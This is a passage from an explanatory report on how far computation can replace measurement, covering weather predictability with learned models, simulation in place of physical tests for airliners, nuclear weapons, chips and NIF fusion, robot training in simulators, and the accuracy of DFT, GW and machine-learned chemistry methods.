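Better measurements probably explain little of DeepMind's extra day, because its competitors can use much the same observations. So earlier forecasts must have lost accuracy to faults in the models as well as to chaos. However, a better five-day forecast is weak evidence about whether a limit exists at two weeks.

### Does the limit lie further out?

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) presents evidence that weather may be predictable more than two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a learned model, from 732 starting times in 2020, then repeatedly adjusted each starting state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in such starting states, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average.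 In a smaller set of forecasts, fitted to 32 days of weather, some skill lasted until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argued that no starting state should have worked for so long if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowledge of the later weather. The adjustments also worked much less well in another learned model, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the day-four error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

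Learned models may also make the weather seem more predictable than it is. When Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting errors a thousandth of today's size in 2023, the errors grew no faster than large ones do. After three days, the energy of the differences in wind was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, a physics-based model. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When Selz and Craig tested six AI models in 2026, none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two of the models when they ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales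 in all four, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales.

Vonich and Hakim had anticipated this objection. They argued that because their adjusted forecasts matched the real atmosphere, small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly, and the slow growth of errors in learned models may be realistic.

Another explanation, from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that the training data leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without reproducing the errors that grow in the small motions. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed rapid error growth much like ICON's, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

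Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it predicted the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible in a physical simulation. Friction smooths out small differences as time runs forwards, so they grow very rapidly when time runs backwards. The network had apparently learned a smoother and more predictable system than the real atmosphere. Such a system can be excellent for forecasting next week's weather and still be a poor guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

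In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast rather than the starting state. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state and 80 per cent from adjusting both. The long forecasts might therefore reflect better starting states, corrections for GraphCast's faults, or overfitting to the particular weather that followed. They write that the possibility of overfitting "raises uncertainty" about their earlier conclusion. A limit of around two weeks is still better supported, although much of that support comes from simulations. A direct test would need starting states far more accurate than any available now.

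### A block of silicon

Missing measurements can prevent a prediction even when nothing is chaotic. For example, how well a block of silicon conducts electricity depends on its impurities. Pure silicon conducts very badly at room temperature, but adding one phosphorus atom for every 50 million silicon atoms lowers its resistance by a factor of about 50,000, because each phosphorus atom supplies an electron that can move freely. An exact solver for Schrödinger's equation could calculate the resistance of any given mixture of atoms, but to predict the resistance of a particular block, an engineer would also need to know which impurities it contains.

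Measuring the resistance takes a minute, but it does not reveal the full mixture either. Boron atoms capture electrons, so each one cancels the effect of one phosphorus atom. A block with one part phosphorus and no boron therefore conducts almost as well as one with two parts phosphorus and one part boron. Repeating the measurement, however often, would not tell them apart, since a tiny change in the amount of phosphorus could make the readings identical. Measuring both blocks as they cool would tell them apart, because the number of free electrons falls faster in the block that contains boron.

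Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Bayes' rule shows why better analysis cannot help. For two explanations A and B and data D,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If A and B make the data equally probable, the middle fraction is 1, and the data leave the odds exactly where they were.

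The unknown parameter may still greatly affect predictions. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. If cases grow by about 20 per cent a day, the two rates could be 0.5 and 0.3 per day, or 0.3 and 0.1. In the standard simple model, the first pair eventually infects about 68 per cent of the population and the second about 94 per cent, if nobody changes their behaviour. No analysis of early case counts can distinguish the two pairs, but doctors can tell them apart by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

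How much people can learn from existing data depends on what else they know. Vonich and Hakim tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The accepted changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, compared with 79 and 14 per cent without the check. Much of the original improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast. The check can still miss errors that both models share. But a more capable AI might find many such comparisons in existing data, and would then need fewer new measurements.

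### Designing systems to be predictable

Engineers can often avoid both limits because they choose what to build. Chip makers, for example, purify silicon until stray impurities are far rarer than the phosphorus or boron they then add deliberately, so the remaining unknown atoms hardly affect the silicon's behaviour.

They also design circuits in which errors shrink. A digital circuit treats a range of voltages as 0 and another range as 1, and each stage pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards its proper value. λ is then negative in the error formula. If each stage halves the error, ten stages reduce it to about a thousandth.

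Engineers may not need to predict the chaotic part of a system in detail. Nobody can forecast every eddy an airliner will meet, but its designers mainly need the average drag and the strongest gusts it is likely to encounter, and they can estimate both despite the chaos. In flight, the autopilot measures the aircraft's motion many times a second and corrects it, so small errors have little time to grow.

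Chaos in nature therefore need not prevent new technology, but engineers cannot redesign everything a technology depends on. Dam builders can specify the concrete, but they still have to drill into the rock below to find its cracks.

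## Where has simulation already replaced physical tests?

Simulation has replaced much of the physical testing of airliners, computer chips and nuclear weapons, though how much depends on what one counts. Engineers in all three fields choose what to build and can draw on decades of measurements.

### Airliner wings

To choose the wing shape for its 767 airliner, Boeing tested 77 wings around 1980 in wind tunnels, which blow air over a scale model and measure the forces on it. For the 787, about 25 years later, it tested 11. Michael Garrett, then Boeing's director of airplane performance, gave both figures to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Michael Garrett*, 2006). He added that the 11 wings had taken fewer people and less time to design, and that the tunnel results matched the calculations.

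Boeing's other counts differ somewhat. Boeing (2003) put the 767's total at more than 50 wing configurations. In *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (Council on Competitiveness, 2009), the Boeing engineer Doug Ball counted only seven wings for recent models such as the 787. He also said the amount of wind-tunnel testing had fallen by only about 50 per cent. Presumably each wing that reached the tunnel went through more tests than before, and Boeing also uses tunnels for much besides choosing a wing.

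Computational fluid dynamics, or CFD, replaced tests of the other wings. A CFD program divides the air around the aircraft into millions of small cells and solves the nineteenth-century equations of fluid flow. The smallest eddies near a wing are far less than a millimetre across, and following them all would take too much computation. Most programs therefore solve for the average flow and represent the eddies with a turbulence model, whose constants come from measurements of simpler flows.

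This works well in cruise, when the air follows the surface of the wing. As a wing approaches a stall, the air breaks away in large, unsteady eddies, and turbulence models become much less reliable. Garrett told the Senate that some flight conditions still could not be simulated well and would continue to need a lot of wind-tunnel time. Calculating the noise of an aircraft at take-off was probably decades away, because short sound waves require a very fine grid and the landing gear, flaps and running engines all add noise. Garrett hoped that Boeing would one day test only two or three wings per aircraft. Boeing still returned to the wind tunnel for the 777X, partly to validate its CFD predictions (Boeing, 2014).

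Regulators have replaced far fewer tests than designers have. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) sets out how manufacturers should show an airliner's performance and handling in flight. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, a group from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, wrote in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025) that certification is still "fundamentally built upon physical testing", even for minor modifications.

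One exception is the radome, a smooth cover over an antenna. If a manufacturer adds one to the fuselage of an airliner that has already passed its flight tests, American and European regulators accept computational fluid dynamics (CFD) as evidence that the aircraft will still meet the rules on vibration. The calculation only has to cover a small change to an aircraft whose behaviour is already known from those tests.

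A manufacturer must also show that an aircraft stays stable after losing an engine at a particular speed, height and angle of bank. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by calculation, told Aerospace America that for many such scenarios the predictions are not accurate enough to replace a flight test, and that nobody knows their margin of error. The unknown margin may be the worse problem, because if engineers knew that a calculated stall speed could be wrong by 3 per cent, they could add 3 per cent and perhaps do without the test.

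### Nuclear weapons

The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices in tests between 1945 and 1992, and has exploded none since. The moratorium on these tests still holds, according to the GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. In place of nuclear explosions, the weapons laboratories use simulations, data from the old tests and a large programme of smaller experiments. Some of these experiments compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Others use lasers to briefly produce temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion.

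Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, argues that this was less of a break than it seems. George Miller designed weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and later directed it. By his account, the laboratories never ran enough tests to measure reliability statistically, and they hardly ever tested a weapon the way the military intended to use it. The tests also revealed little about what happened inside the device, because so little information gets out of a nuclear explosion. Designers could infer the total energy released, but they had to work out most of the details from simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

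Those simulations have improved a great deal. In the testing era, designers had to calibrate their programs to individual tests, sometimes in different ways for weapons of the same family. Oreskes and colleagues distrusted groundwater models partly because modellers had to keep adjusting them in a similar way. The laboratories' computers are now about ten million times more powerful than they were then, and Miller reports that one set of calculations can match the test results for a broad category of weapons, often without much recalibration. No single approach yet reproduces the results of all the tests.

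The old tests also exposed errors that the laboratories corrected much later. From the 1960s onwards, calculations of certain tests seemed to show that energy was not conserved, which is impossible. After testing ended, researchers resolved the discrepancy with better theory, better simulations and new experiments. A program that reproduces many different tests, including some that its developers could not explain for years, deserves more trust than one fitted to a single result.

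Some specialists remain unconvinced. In *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (2025), Mark Schneider compared the policy to putting new aircraft into service without ever flying them, and argued that nobody can demonstrate how an aged weapon would perform without exploding one. Miller replies that the laboratories can measure how the materials have aged and calculate whether the changes come near the point of failure. This argument is indirect, and outsiders cannot fully check it because most of the evidence is secret. Miller also helped to set up the programme, but told Congress in March 1992 that the country was not ready to accept much tighter limits on testing, and says the work since then has removed that objection.

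A few new tests would not settle the matter either. If one weapon in twenty were faulty, three tests would all succeed 86 per cent of the time. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and worries that such successes could add to it.

Miller's defence applies only to weapons that stay close to designs from the testing era and have enough margin against failure. So far the laboratories have mostly refurbished such weapons, and they are only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details. The government also maintains its readiness to conduct a real test underground (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

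Replacing the tests has also been expensive. The responsible agency's budget for research, testing and engineering is about $3.3 billion, roughly twice the testing programme's 1985 cost, adjusted for inflation. Schneider thinks tests would be the cheaper way to gain confidence. Miller answers that the cost of testing has risen much faster than inflation and that paying for it would ruin the present programme.

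### Computer chips

Chip designers depend even more on simulation during development, because manufacturing each version takes months and can cost many millions of dollars. They describe a circuit in code, run the code on test inputs, and use other programs to calculate the circuit's timing and power use. Digital circuits are especially well suited to simulation because they correct small voltage errors, which lets a simulator for most purposes treat every signal as exactly 0 or 1 and ignore the underlying physics.

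Even so, the first manufactured version of a chip is rarely good enough to sell. Siemens, which makes chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers about their projects. In the surveys from 2010 to 2020, between 30 and 33 per cent reported success with the first version, except in 2018, when 26 per cent did (Verification Academy, *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*). The figure fell to 24 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2024 (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*), and to 5 per cent by 2026 (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026).

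Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered the survey. Siemens changed its recruitment method in 2024, so the earlier figures are not strictly comparable. It kept the same method in 2026, when 320 participants worked on chips of this kind, according to the executive findings of Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. That sample is too large for chance to explain a drop from 14 to 5 per cent. But an unusually large share of these participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that better checking had roughly kept pace with larger designs for most of the past 20 years.

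Simulation can't test a chip completely, mainly because there are too many possible inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take 10^22 years. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that a multiplier is correct, but they can't do the same for a whole processor running every program its customers may write. Simulating a whole chip is also slow. At a thousand clock cycles a second, simulating one second of a 3-gigahertz chip's operation takes 35 days. Special hardware that imitates the chip might run a thousand times faster, but would still take 50 minutes. The manufactured chip takes one second, so engineers often find the remaining faults by running it.

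Errors in the logic are still a major cause of new versions, and engineers also report problems with software, power, timing and security. Siemens has not established why the success rate fell. In many of these cases, the simulator would have shown the fault if someone had given it the right input. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the accuracy of chip simulation, which still saves chip makers from building a prototype for every error they correct. But even with accurate equations, simulation can miss faults when a system can get into far more situations than anyone can try.

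### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) provides the best-known case of a simulation whose predictions were too optimistic. The facility is used partly to help maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. Its 192 lasers heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen about two millimetres across. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, fusion heats it further, which speeds up the reaction. Ignition is usually defined as fusion releasing more energy than the lasers delivered.

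Simulations had indicated that the design for NIF's first ignition campaign, which ran from 2009 to 2012, should ignite. It never came close. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce a later analysis of one shot from March 2012, in which physicists added the capsule's imperfections to the simulation:

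| What the simulation included | Neutrons produced | Multiple of the measured number |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly symmetrical implosion | 3.3 × 10^16 | 79 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10^15 | 9.3 |
| The membrane that held the capsule only | 2.2 × 10^15 | 5.2 |
| All known imperfections, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.6 |
| All known imperfections, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10^14 | 1.4 |

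The membrane, which the physicists call a tent, did the most damage. Although extremely thin, it disturbed the surface of the capsule, and the implosion magnified the disturbance until cold fuel pierced the hot centre. The designers had underestimated the importance of details that could be explained without new laws of physics, and they learned where to look from the disappointing shots. The close match in the last row is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, since the physicists already knew the result.

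Over the next nine years the NIF teams changed the laser pulse, switched from plastic capsules to diamond and made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. When the teams repeated the shot with nominally identical capsules, the yields were much lower. Near the threshold of ignition, tiny differences in the capsules and laser pulses evidently had a large effect on the yield.

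These disappointing repeats made a good forecast possible. As Kustowski and colleagues describe, the team ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of eight inputs, such as the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material that mixed into the fuel. They then had to work out which combinations of hidden flaws could explain the measurements from each shot. This needed about a million runs, so they trained a neural network to imitate the simulation results. Comparing the repeats showed how much the flaws varied between shots. Finally, the team used a few dozen new simulations to adapt the network to a new design, applied the same variation and calculated the range of likely yields.

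In earlier related work, *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, 2021) reported that models trained on both simulations and experiments cut prediction errors from as much as 110 per cent to less than 7 per cent.

The new design used 8 per cent more laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule. A few days before the shot, the team told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was just over 50 per cent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the chance at 50.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the earlier one. The shot, on 5 December 2022, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy using 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

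Later accounts gave higher odds. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance at more than 70 per cent, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74. One success is only about one and a half times as likely at 74 per cent as at 50, so it barely helps to show which figure is right. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same design also agreed with the predictions, which is stronger evidence for the model. Even so, the model was forecasting the effect of a modest change to a design that NIF had already fired several times.

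### Chess and robots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation of the world requires a lot of real-world data. He disagrees with people who expect AI to master science and technology as it mastered chess, where programs have become much stronger than any person since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The rules of chess determine every legal move and who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and everything it learns will be true of real chess. Nobody has a comparably complete set of rules for simulating a fusion capsule with a membrane around it.

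Many robots learn by practising in a simulator. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking, and thousands of copies can practise at once. However, the simulator never quite matches real conditions. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a real motor may respond a few milliseconds late. Software trained in only one version of the simulator tends to rely on that version's quirks and then fail on the real robot.

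Developers deal with this by randomising the physics. In each practice run, the simulator picks new values for friction, weight, motor strength and delays from a plausible range. If the friction between a robot's fingers and a block is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, developers can let the software practise across that whole range instead of measuring the exact value. The software learns either to cope with any value or to adjust its grip to how the block responds. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robotic hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before it failed or dropped the block, compared with zero without randomisation. Some of the gap between simulation and reality remained, as the same software averaged about 43 turns in simulation and 19 on the real hand.

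Randomisation tends to make a robot move cautiously, because its software must cope with every kind of floor, including slippery ones. It also prepares the software only for effects that the simulator includes. If no version of the simulator has motors that weaken as they heat up, the software isn't trained to handle that weakening.

ASAP, a 2025 project by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, aimed to make humanoid robots move with more agility. The researchers trained control software in simulation to copy athletes' jumps and kicks, then ran it on a real robot and recorded where the robot's movements differed from the simulated ones. A second neural network learned to correct the simulator so that it behaved more like the real robot, and the software practised again in the corrected simulator. The real robot then followed the intended movements more closely, though still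 imperfectly. During data collection, motors overheated and two robots were damaged, which limited how many movements the team could record. In the tests on the real robot, the team corrected only the ankles.

The robot results support Lee's main point, since the best ones still needed measurements from real machines. They also show that "a lot" of data can overstate what is needed. Randomisation lets developers use a rough range and more computation in place of an exact measurement, and a fairly small set of recordings can then correct some of the remaining error. At NIF, a handful of repeated shots was enough to turn tens of thousands of simulations into a useful forecast. The simulator already contained most of the physics, so the measurements had to settle only a few unknowns, whereas a field with poor equations would need far more measurements.

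Robots can also correct a movement that starts to go wrong, as an autopilot does, so the simulator doesn't have to predict every slip accurately. Nobody can adjust a NIF fusion shot partway through, because it is over in billionths of a second.

### Conditions for replacing a test

To replace a test, a simulation must first use equations that hold in the range where engineers want to use them. The same equations govern airflow in cruise and in a stall, but the approximation that computers can solve in a practical amount of time is good only in cruise. Engineers therefore have to check whether a program can handle the particular flow they want to simulate.

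Where simulation has replaced physical tests, it usually relies on the results of past tests. Weapons designers have results from more than a thousand explosions, and engineers who add a radome to an existing aircraft can use the original aircraft's flight tests. Those flight tests would be much less informative about an airliner without a separate fuselage or tail.

Safety margins determine how accurate the simulation has to be. Suppose a program can be wrong by 20 per cent about the load that breaks a wooden beam. If it predicts 2.5 tonnes, the beam should hold at least 2 tonnes, and a builder who needs it to carry half a tonne can skip the test. If the same program predicts 0.55 tonnes for a slimmer beam, that beam could break at 0.44 tonnes, so it needs a physical test. Early NIF designs had similarly thin margins, and their errors also multiplied during the implosion.

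Engineers can create some of this margin by choosing designs that are easier to predict. The thicker capsule of 2022 tolerated flaws that had spoiled earlier shots, which made ignition more likely and easier to forecast. Weapons designers have also added margin wherever they could. But extra margin often has drawbacks. A thick beam uses more wood, and an airliner with a wing strong enough to be safe despite any error in the calculations would burn too much fuel. Much engineering progress consists of cutting such margins, and engineers have usually needed tests to learn how much they could cut.

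These conditions can partly make up for one another. A large margin can compensate for a crude equation, as in the floor of an ordinary house, and a robot's constant corrections can compensate for a crude simulator. A wholly new technology has no past tests, and its designers may not yet know which details matter. But they can use measurements from related technologies and proceed in small steps, so that each prediction stays close to the last result. The NIF teams worked this way after 2012 and took another ten years to achieve ignition.

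## How well does computation predict chemical behaviour and new materials?

Chemists can solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for almost nothing larger than a small molecule, so they solve an approximate version, and its errors determine which measurements they can skip. Researchers looking for a new material also need to know which arrangement of atoms will form when they make it, which may differ from the one they simulated.

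### How density functional theory works

Most of these calculations use DFT, which works with the density of the electrons instead of their wave function. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density is enough, in principle, to determine the lowest energy of a molecule or solid. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a practical way to use it. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel one another and respond only to a shared field. With the right field, the imaginary electrons have the same density as the real ones, and a computer can work out their states without storing the full wave function. The energy of the electrons is then

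$$E = T + E_{\text{nuclei}} + E_{\text{cloud}} + E_{\text{xc}}$$

T is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and E_nuclei comes from their attraction to the nuclei. E_cloud is the repulsion they would have if their charge formed a smooth cloud. A computer can calculate these three terms accurately. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, mostly the tendency of real electrons to stay apart. It is a small part of the total, but errors in it can change whether the calculation predicts that a reaction will occur.

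The program starts with a guessed density, calculates the field from it, solves for the imaginary electrons in that field and adds up their density. It repeats these steps from the new density until the density stops changing. Every part of the calculation follows from the theory except the formula for E_xc, which has to be approximated.

The simplest version is the local density approximation (LDA). At each point, it uses the exchange-correlation energy of an infinite, uniform gas of electrons with the same density. Electrons in a molecule are bunched around the nuclei, so later formulas also account for how steeply the density changes. Hybrid formulas add a term that depends on the imaginary electrons' individual wave functions, which takes more computation.

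Chemists now have hundreds of such formulas. They often choose one by looking at benchmark studies or experimental results (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). Some of a DFT calculation's accuracy may therefore come from experiments on similar substances, even if nothing in the calculation was fitted to the substance being studied.

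### The band gap

A band gap is a range of energies that no electron in a pure crystal can have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and how much sunlight a solar cell can absorb. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and photons of visible light have energies from about 1.7 to 3.1 eV. Band gaps are fairly easy to measure, so they are a good test of calculation.

Simple DFT does badly on this test. Its formula for E_xc is crude, and the calculated gap is a difference between the energies of imaginary electrons. Even a perfect formula would usually give too small a gap when physicists use it this way. The GW method instead calculates the energy needed to add a real electron to the crystal or remove one. It includes the way the other electrons shift and partly screen the newcomer's charge. (G stands for the motion of the added electron and W for the screened repulsion.)

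GW needs much more computation than DFT. For N electrons, the time for simple DFT grows roughly as N³ and the time for GW as N⁴. If a 128-core computer takes one minute for DFT on 100 electrons and 100 minutes for GW, then 1,000 electrons take more than 16 hours with DFT and nearly two years with GW. For 10,000 electrons, DFT takes nearly two years and GW about 19,000 years. Computer scientists call both methods efficient because their running times grow polynomially, but a computer a thousand times faster would let GW handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

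Figures from 2006 show how much accuracy the extra computation bought. In that year van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, reported these results for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor common in lasers:

| Method (2006 data) | Band gap of gallium arsenide | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple DFT (LDA) | 0.21 eV | −86% |
| GW, one correction to the DFT result | 1.29 eV | −15% |
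| GW, repeated until the answer settles | 1.77 eV | +16% |
| Measurement | 1.52 eV | |

The repeated version overestimated the band gap by 0.1 to 0.2 eV in most of the simple semiconductors tested. These errors were consistent, so an engineer could partly correct for them. For titanium dioxide, which has a more complicated electronic structure, it predicted a gap of 3.78 eV, compared with a measured gap of about 3.1 eV.

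Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) tested the current methods on a much wider range of materials in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*. The GW method from 2006 overestimated the gap by 0.55 eV on average in this set, partly because it included many insulators with large gaps. A newer version also includes the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. On the 94 materials for which every method gave a result, its average error was 0.30 eV, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two of the best DFT formulas. With an error of 0.3 eV, a calculation could still predict that a green LED would emit orange-red light.

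Computing time also limited the test. Großmann and colleagues had experimental values for 472 materials, but tried the most accurate methods only on the 171 whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer. The newest version finished on 101 of them, and most of the other calculations ran out of memory or time. The whole project used several million processor hours.

A correct answer can also be partly luck. For diamond's band gap, the newest method gives 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. The method leaves out atomic vibrations, which lower the real gap by about 0.4 eV, but another approximation happens to cancel most of that error. Oreskes and colleagues warned of such cancelling errors in groundwater models.

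When a calculation and an experiment disagree, the experiment is sometimes wrong. A published experiment put the band gap of barium oxide at 4.8 eV, while the calculation gave 4.07 eV. Großmann and colleagues found two older experiments with results of 4.10 and 4.04 eV, and signs that the surface of the sample in the 4.8 eV experiment had reacted with carbon dioxide. For beryllium selenide, the calculation gave 3.98 eV, while an experiment had reported 5.5 eV. A later X-ray study found 3.8 eV, and the earlier experiment had probably measured a different, larger gap in the same crystal. In both cases the calculation was more reliable than the experiment that disagreed with it, but it took other experiments to show this.

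### Chemical accuracy

Chemists care most about energy differences, such as the height of the barrier a reaction has to cross or the energy a drug releases when it binds to a protein. They usually aim for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, known as chemical accuracy. That is about one part in 48,000 of a water molecule's total electronic energy. Density functional theory (DFT) comes close only because most of its error is the same before and after a reaction and cancels out.

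The target is so strict because rates depend exponentially on energy. If a calculation gets a barrier wrong by an amount ΔE, it gets the rate wrong by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta E/RT}$$

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is 0.59 kilocalories per mole. An error of 1.4 therefore changes the rate tenfold, and an error of 5 changes it more than four thousandfold. The same formula applies to binding strength. If a drug appears to occupy half its targets at a concentration of 10 nanomoles per litre, an error of 1.4 kilocalories means that the true figure may be 1 or 100.

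The effect of this error depends on the temperature and on which catalysts are compared. At 500 °C, the same error of 1.4 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate by a factor of only about 2.5. A chemist can also expect much of the error to cancel when comparing two very similar catalysts, but not when comparing a catalyst that contains iron with one that contains only carbon and nitrogen.

### Learning the missing formula

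Machine learning has recently improved the formula for E_xc itself. Microsoft's Skala is a small neural network that calculates E_xc from the density and a few related quantities. Luise and colleagues trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from much slower wave-function calculations that agree with experiment to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. DFT calculations that use Skala can therefore be more accurate than those that use older formulas.

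Traditional fast formulas treat each point in space separately. Skala also combines information from different points around the same atom, which roughly halves its error. On a graphics processor, calculating E_xc with Skala took at most about 30 per cent longer than with a good traditional formula, while hybrid formulas took three to six times as long as Skala.

The standard test for such formulas is a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, mostly involving the lighter, non-metallic elements. Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best established hybrid tested and 6.4 for B3LYP, a popular older hybrid. Luise and colleagues also tested Skala on the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. For the 183 molecules with ordinary electronic structure, the average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole, which is within chemical accuracy.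 Including 17 harder molecules, of a type missing from the largest part of the training data, raised the average to 1.23.

Errors on individual problems can differ greatly from the average. For Diels–Alder reactions, which join two molecules into a ring, Skala's error was 0.4 kilocalories per mole and B3LYP's was 8.0. For different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error was 8.2 and B3LYP's was 2.4. So a chemist still has to know whether a formula works for the kind of molecule being studied.

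Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, tested Skala on solids, although its training data contained only molecules and single atoms. For 13 forms of ice, its energies differed from those of a more accurate type of calculation by only 0.28 kilocalories per mole on average. Its average band-gap error for 15 materials was 0.43 eV, about the same as a widely used hybrid's and well below LDA's 1.41 eV. But it underestimated the spacing of atoms in all ten simple crystals tested, by between 0.7 and 3.1 per cent in the most accurate series of calculations.

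The error for ice also depended heavily on a numerical setting. A DFT program builds the electrons' wave functions out of simpler mathematical functions, and using a smaller set of these raised the average error from 0.28 to 5.1 kilocalories per mole. Skala was the same in both calculations, so the extra error came from the way the program solved the formula, but a user could easily have blamed the formula itself.

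Skala's developers also trained it only on molecules in their lowest-energy states. *Beyond the Ground State*, from November 2026, tests it on molecules that have absorbed light. For the most common kind of excitation, the paper reports an average error of 0.17 eV in one group of molecules, lower than for three standard formulas. In another group the error was 0.42 eV (nearly 10 kilocalories per mole), and the older hybrid PBE0 did better with 0.34 eV.

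Metals remain particularly difficult. Skala was trained on isolated atoms of transition metals such as iron and nickel, which many catalysts contain, but not on their compounds. It already does about as well as established formulas on some of these compounds, but Luise and colleagues expect that improving it further will require far more data. They also say that nobody can yet produce accurate reference data on a large scale for molecules whose electrons interact most strongly. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) describes a rival formula that uses more built-in physics, partly because training data are much harder to obtain for solids. This formula matches hybrids on molecules and improves on simpler DFT for reactions at metal surfaces.

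These results weaken the argument that approximate quantum mechanics will always be too inaccurate to replace chemical measurements. Skala became more accurate as its training data grew, and its running time stayed low. For familiar organic molecules, a chemist can now calculate many reaction energies about as accurately as they need. The gains are smallest for substances for which good reference calculations are hardest to produce, so measurements will probably remain necessary longest for them.

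### Learned potentials

Learned interatomic potentials are models trained to predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. To train them, Meta and its partners released OMol25, a dataset of more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecules with up to 350 atoms. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) report in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* that the calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or about 750,000 years on a single core.

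They tested several networks on practical tasks. These are the errors of UMA-S-1.2, one of the newest:

| Energy difference | Average error against DFT, in kilocalories per mole |
|---|---|
| Between different shapes of the same molecule | 0.09 |
| When a molecule gains or loses a proton | 0.53 |
| When a small molecule binds to a piece of protein | 1.54 |
| When a molecule gains or loses an electron | 4.08 |
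| Between different spin states of the electrons | 5.69 |

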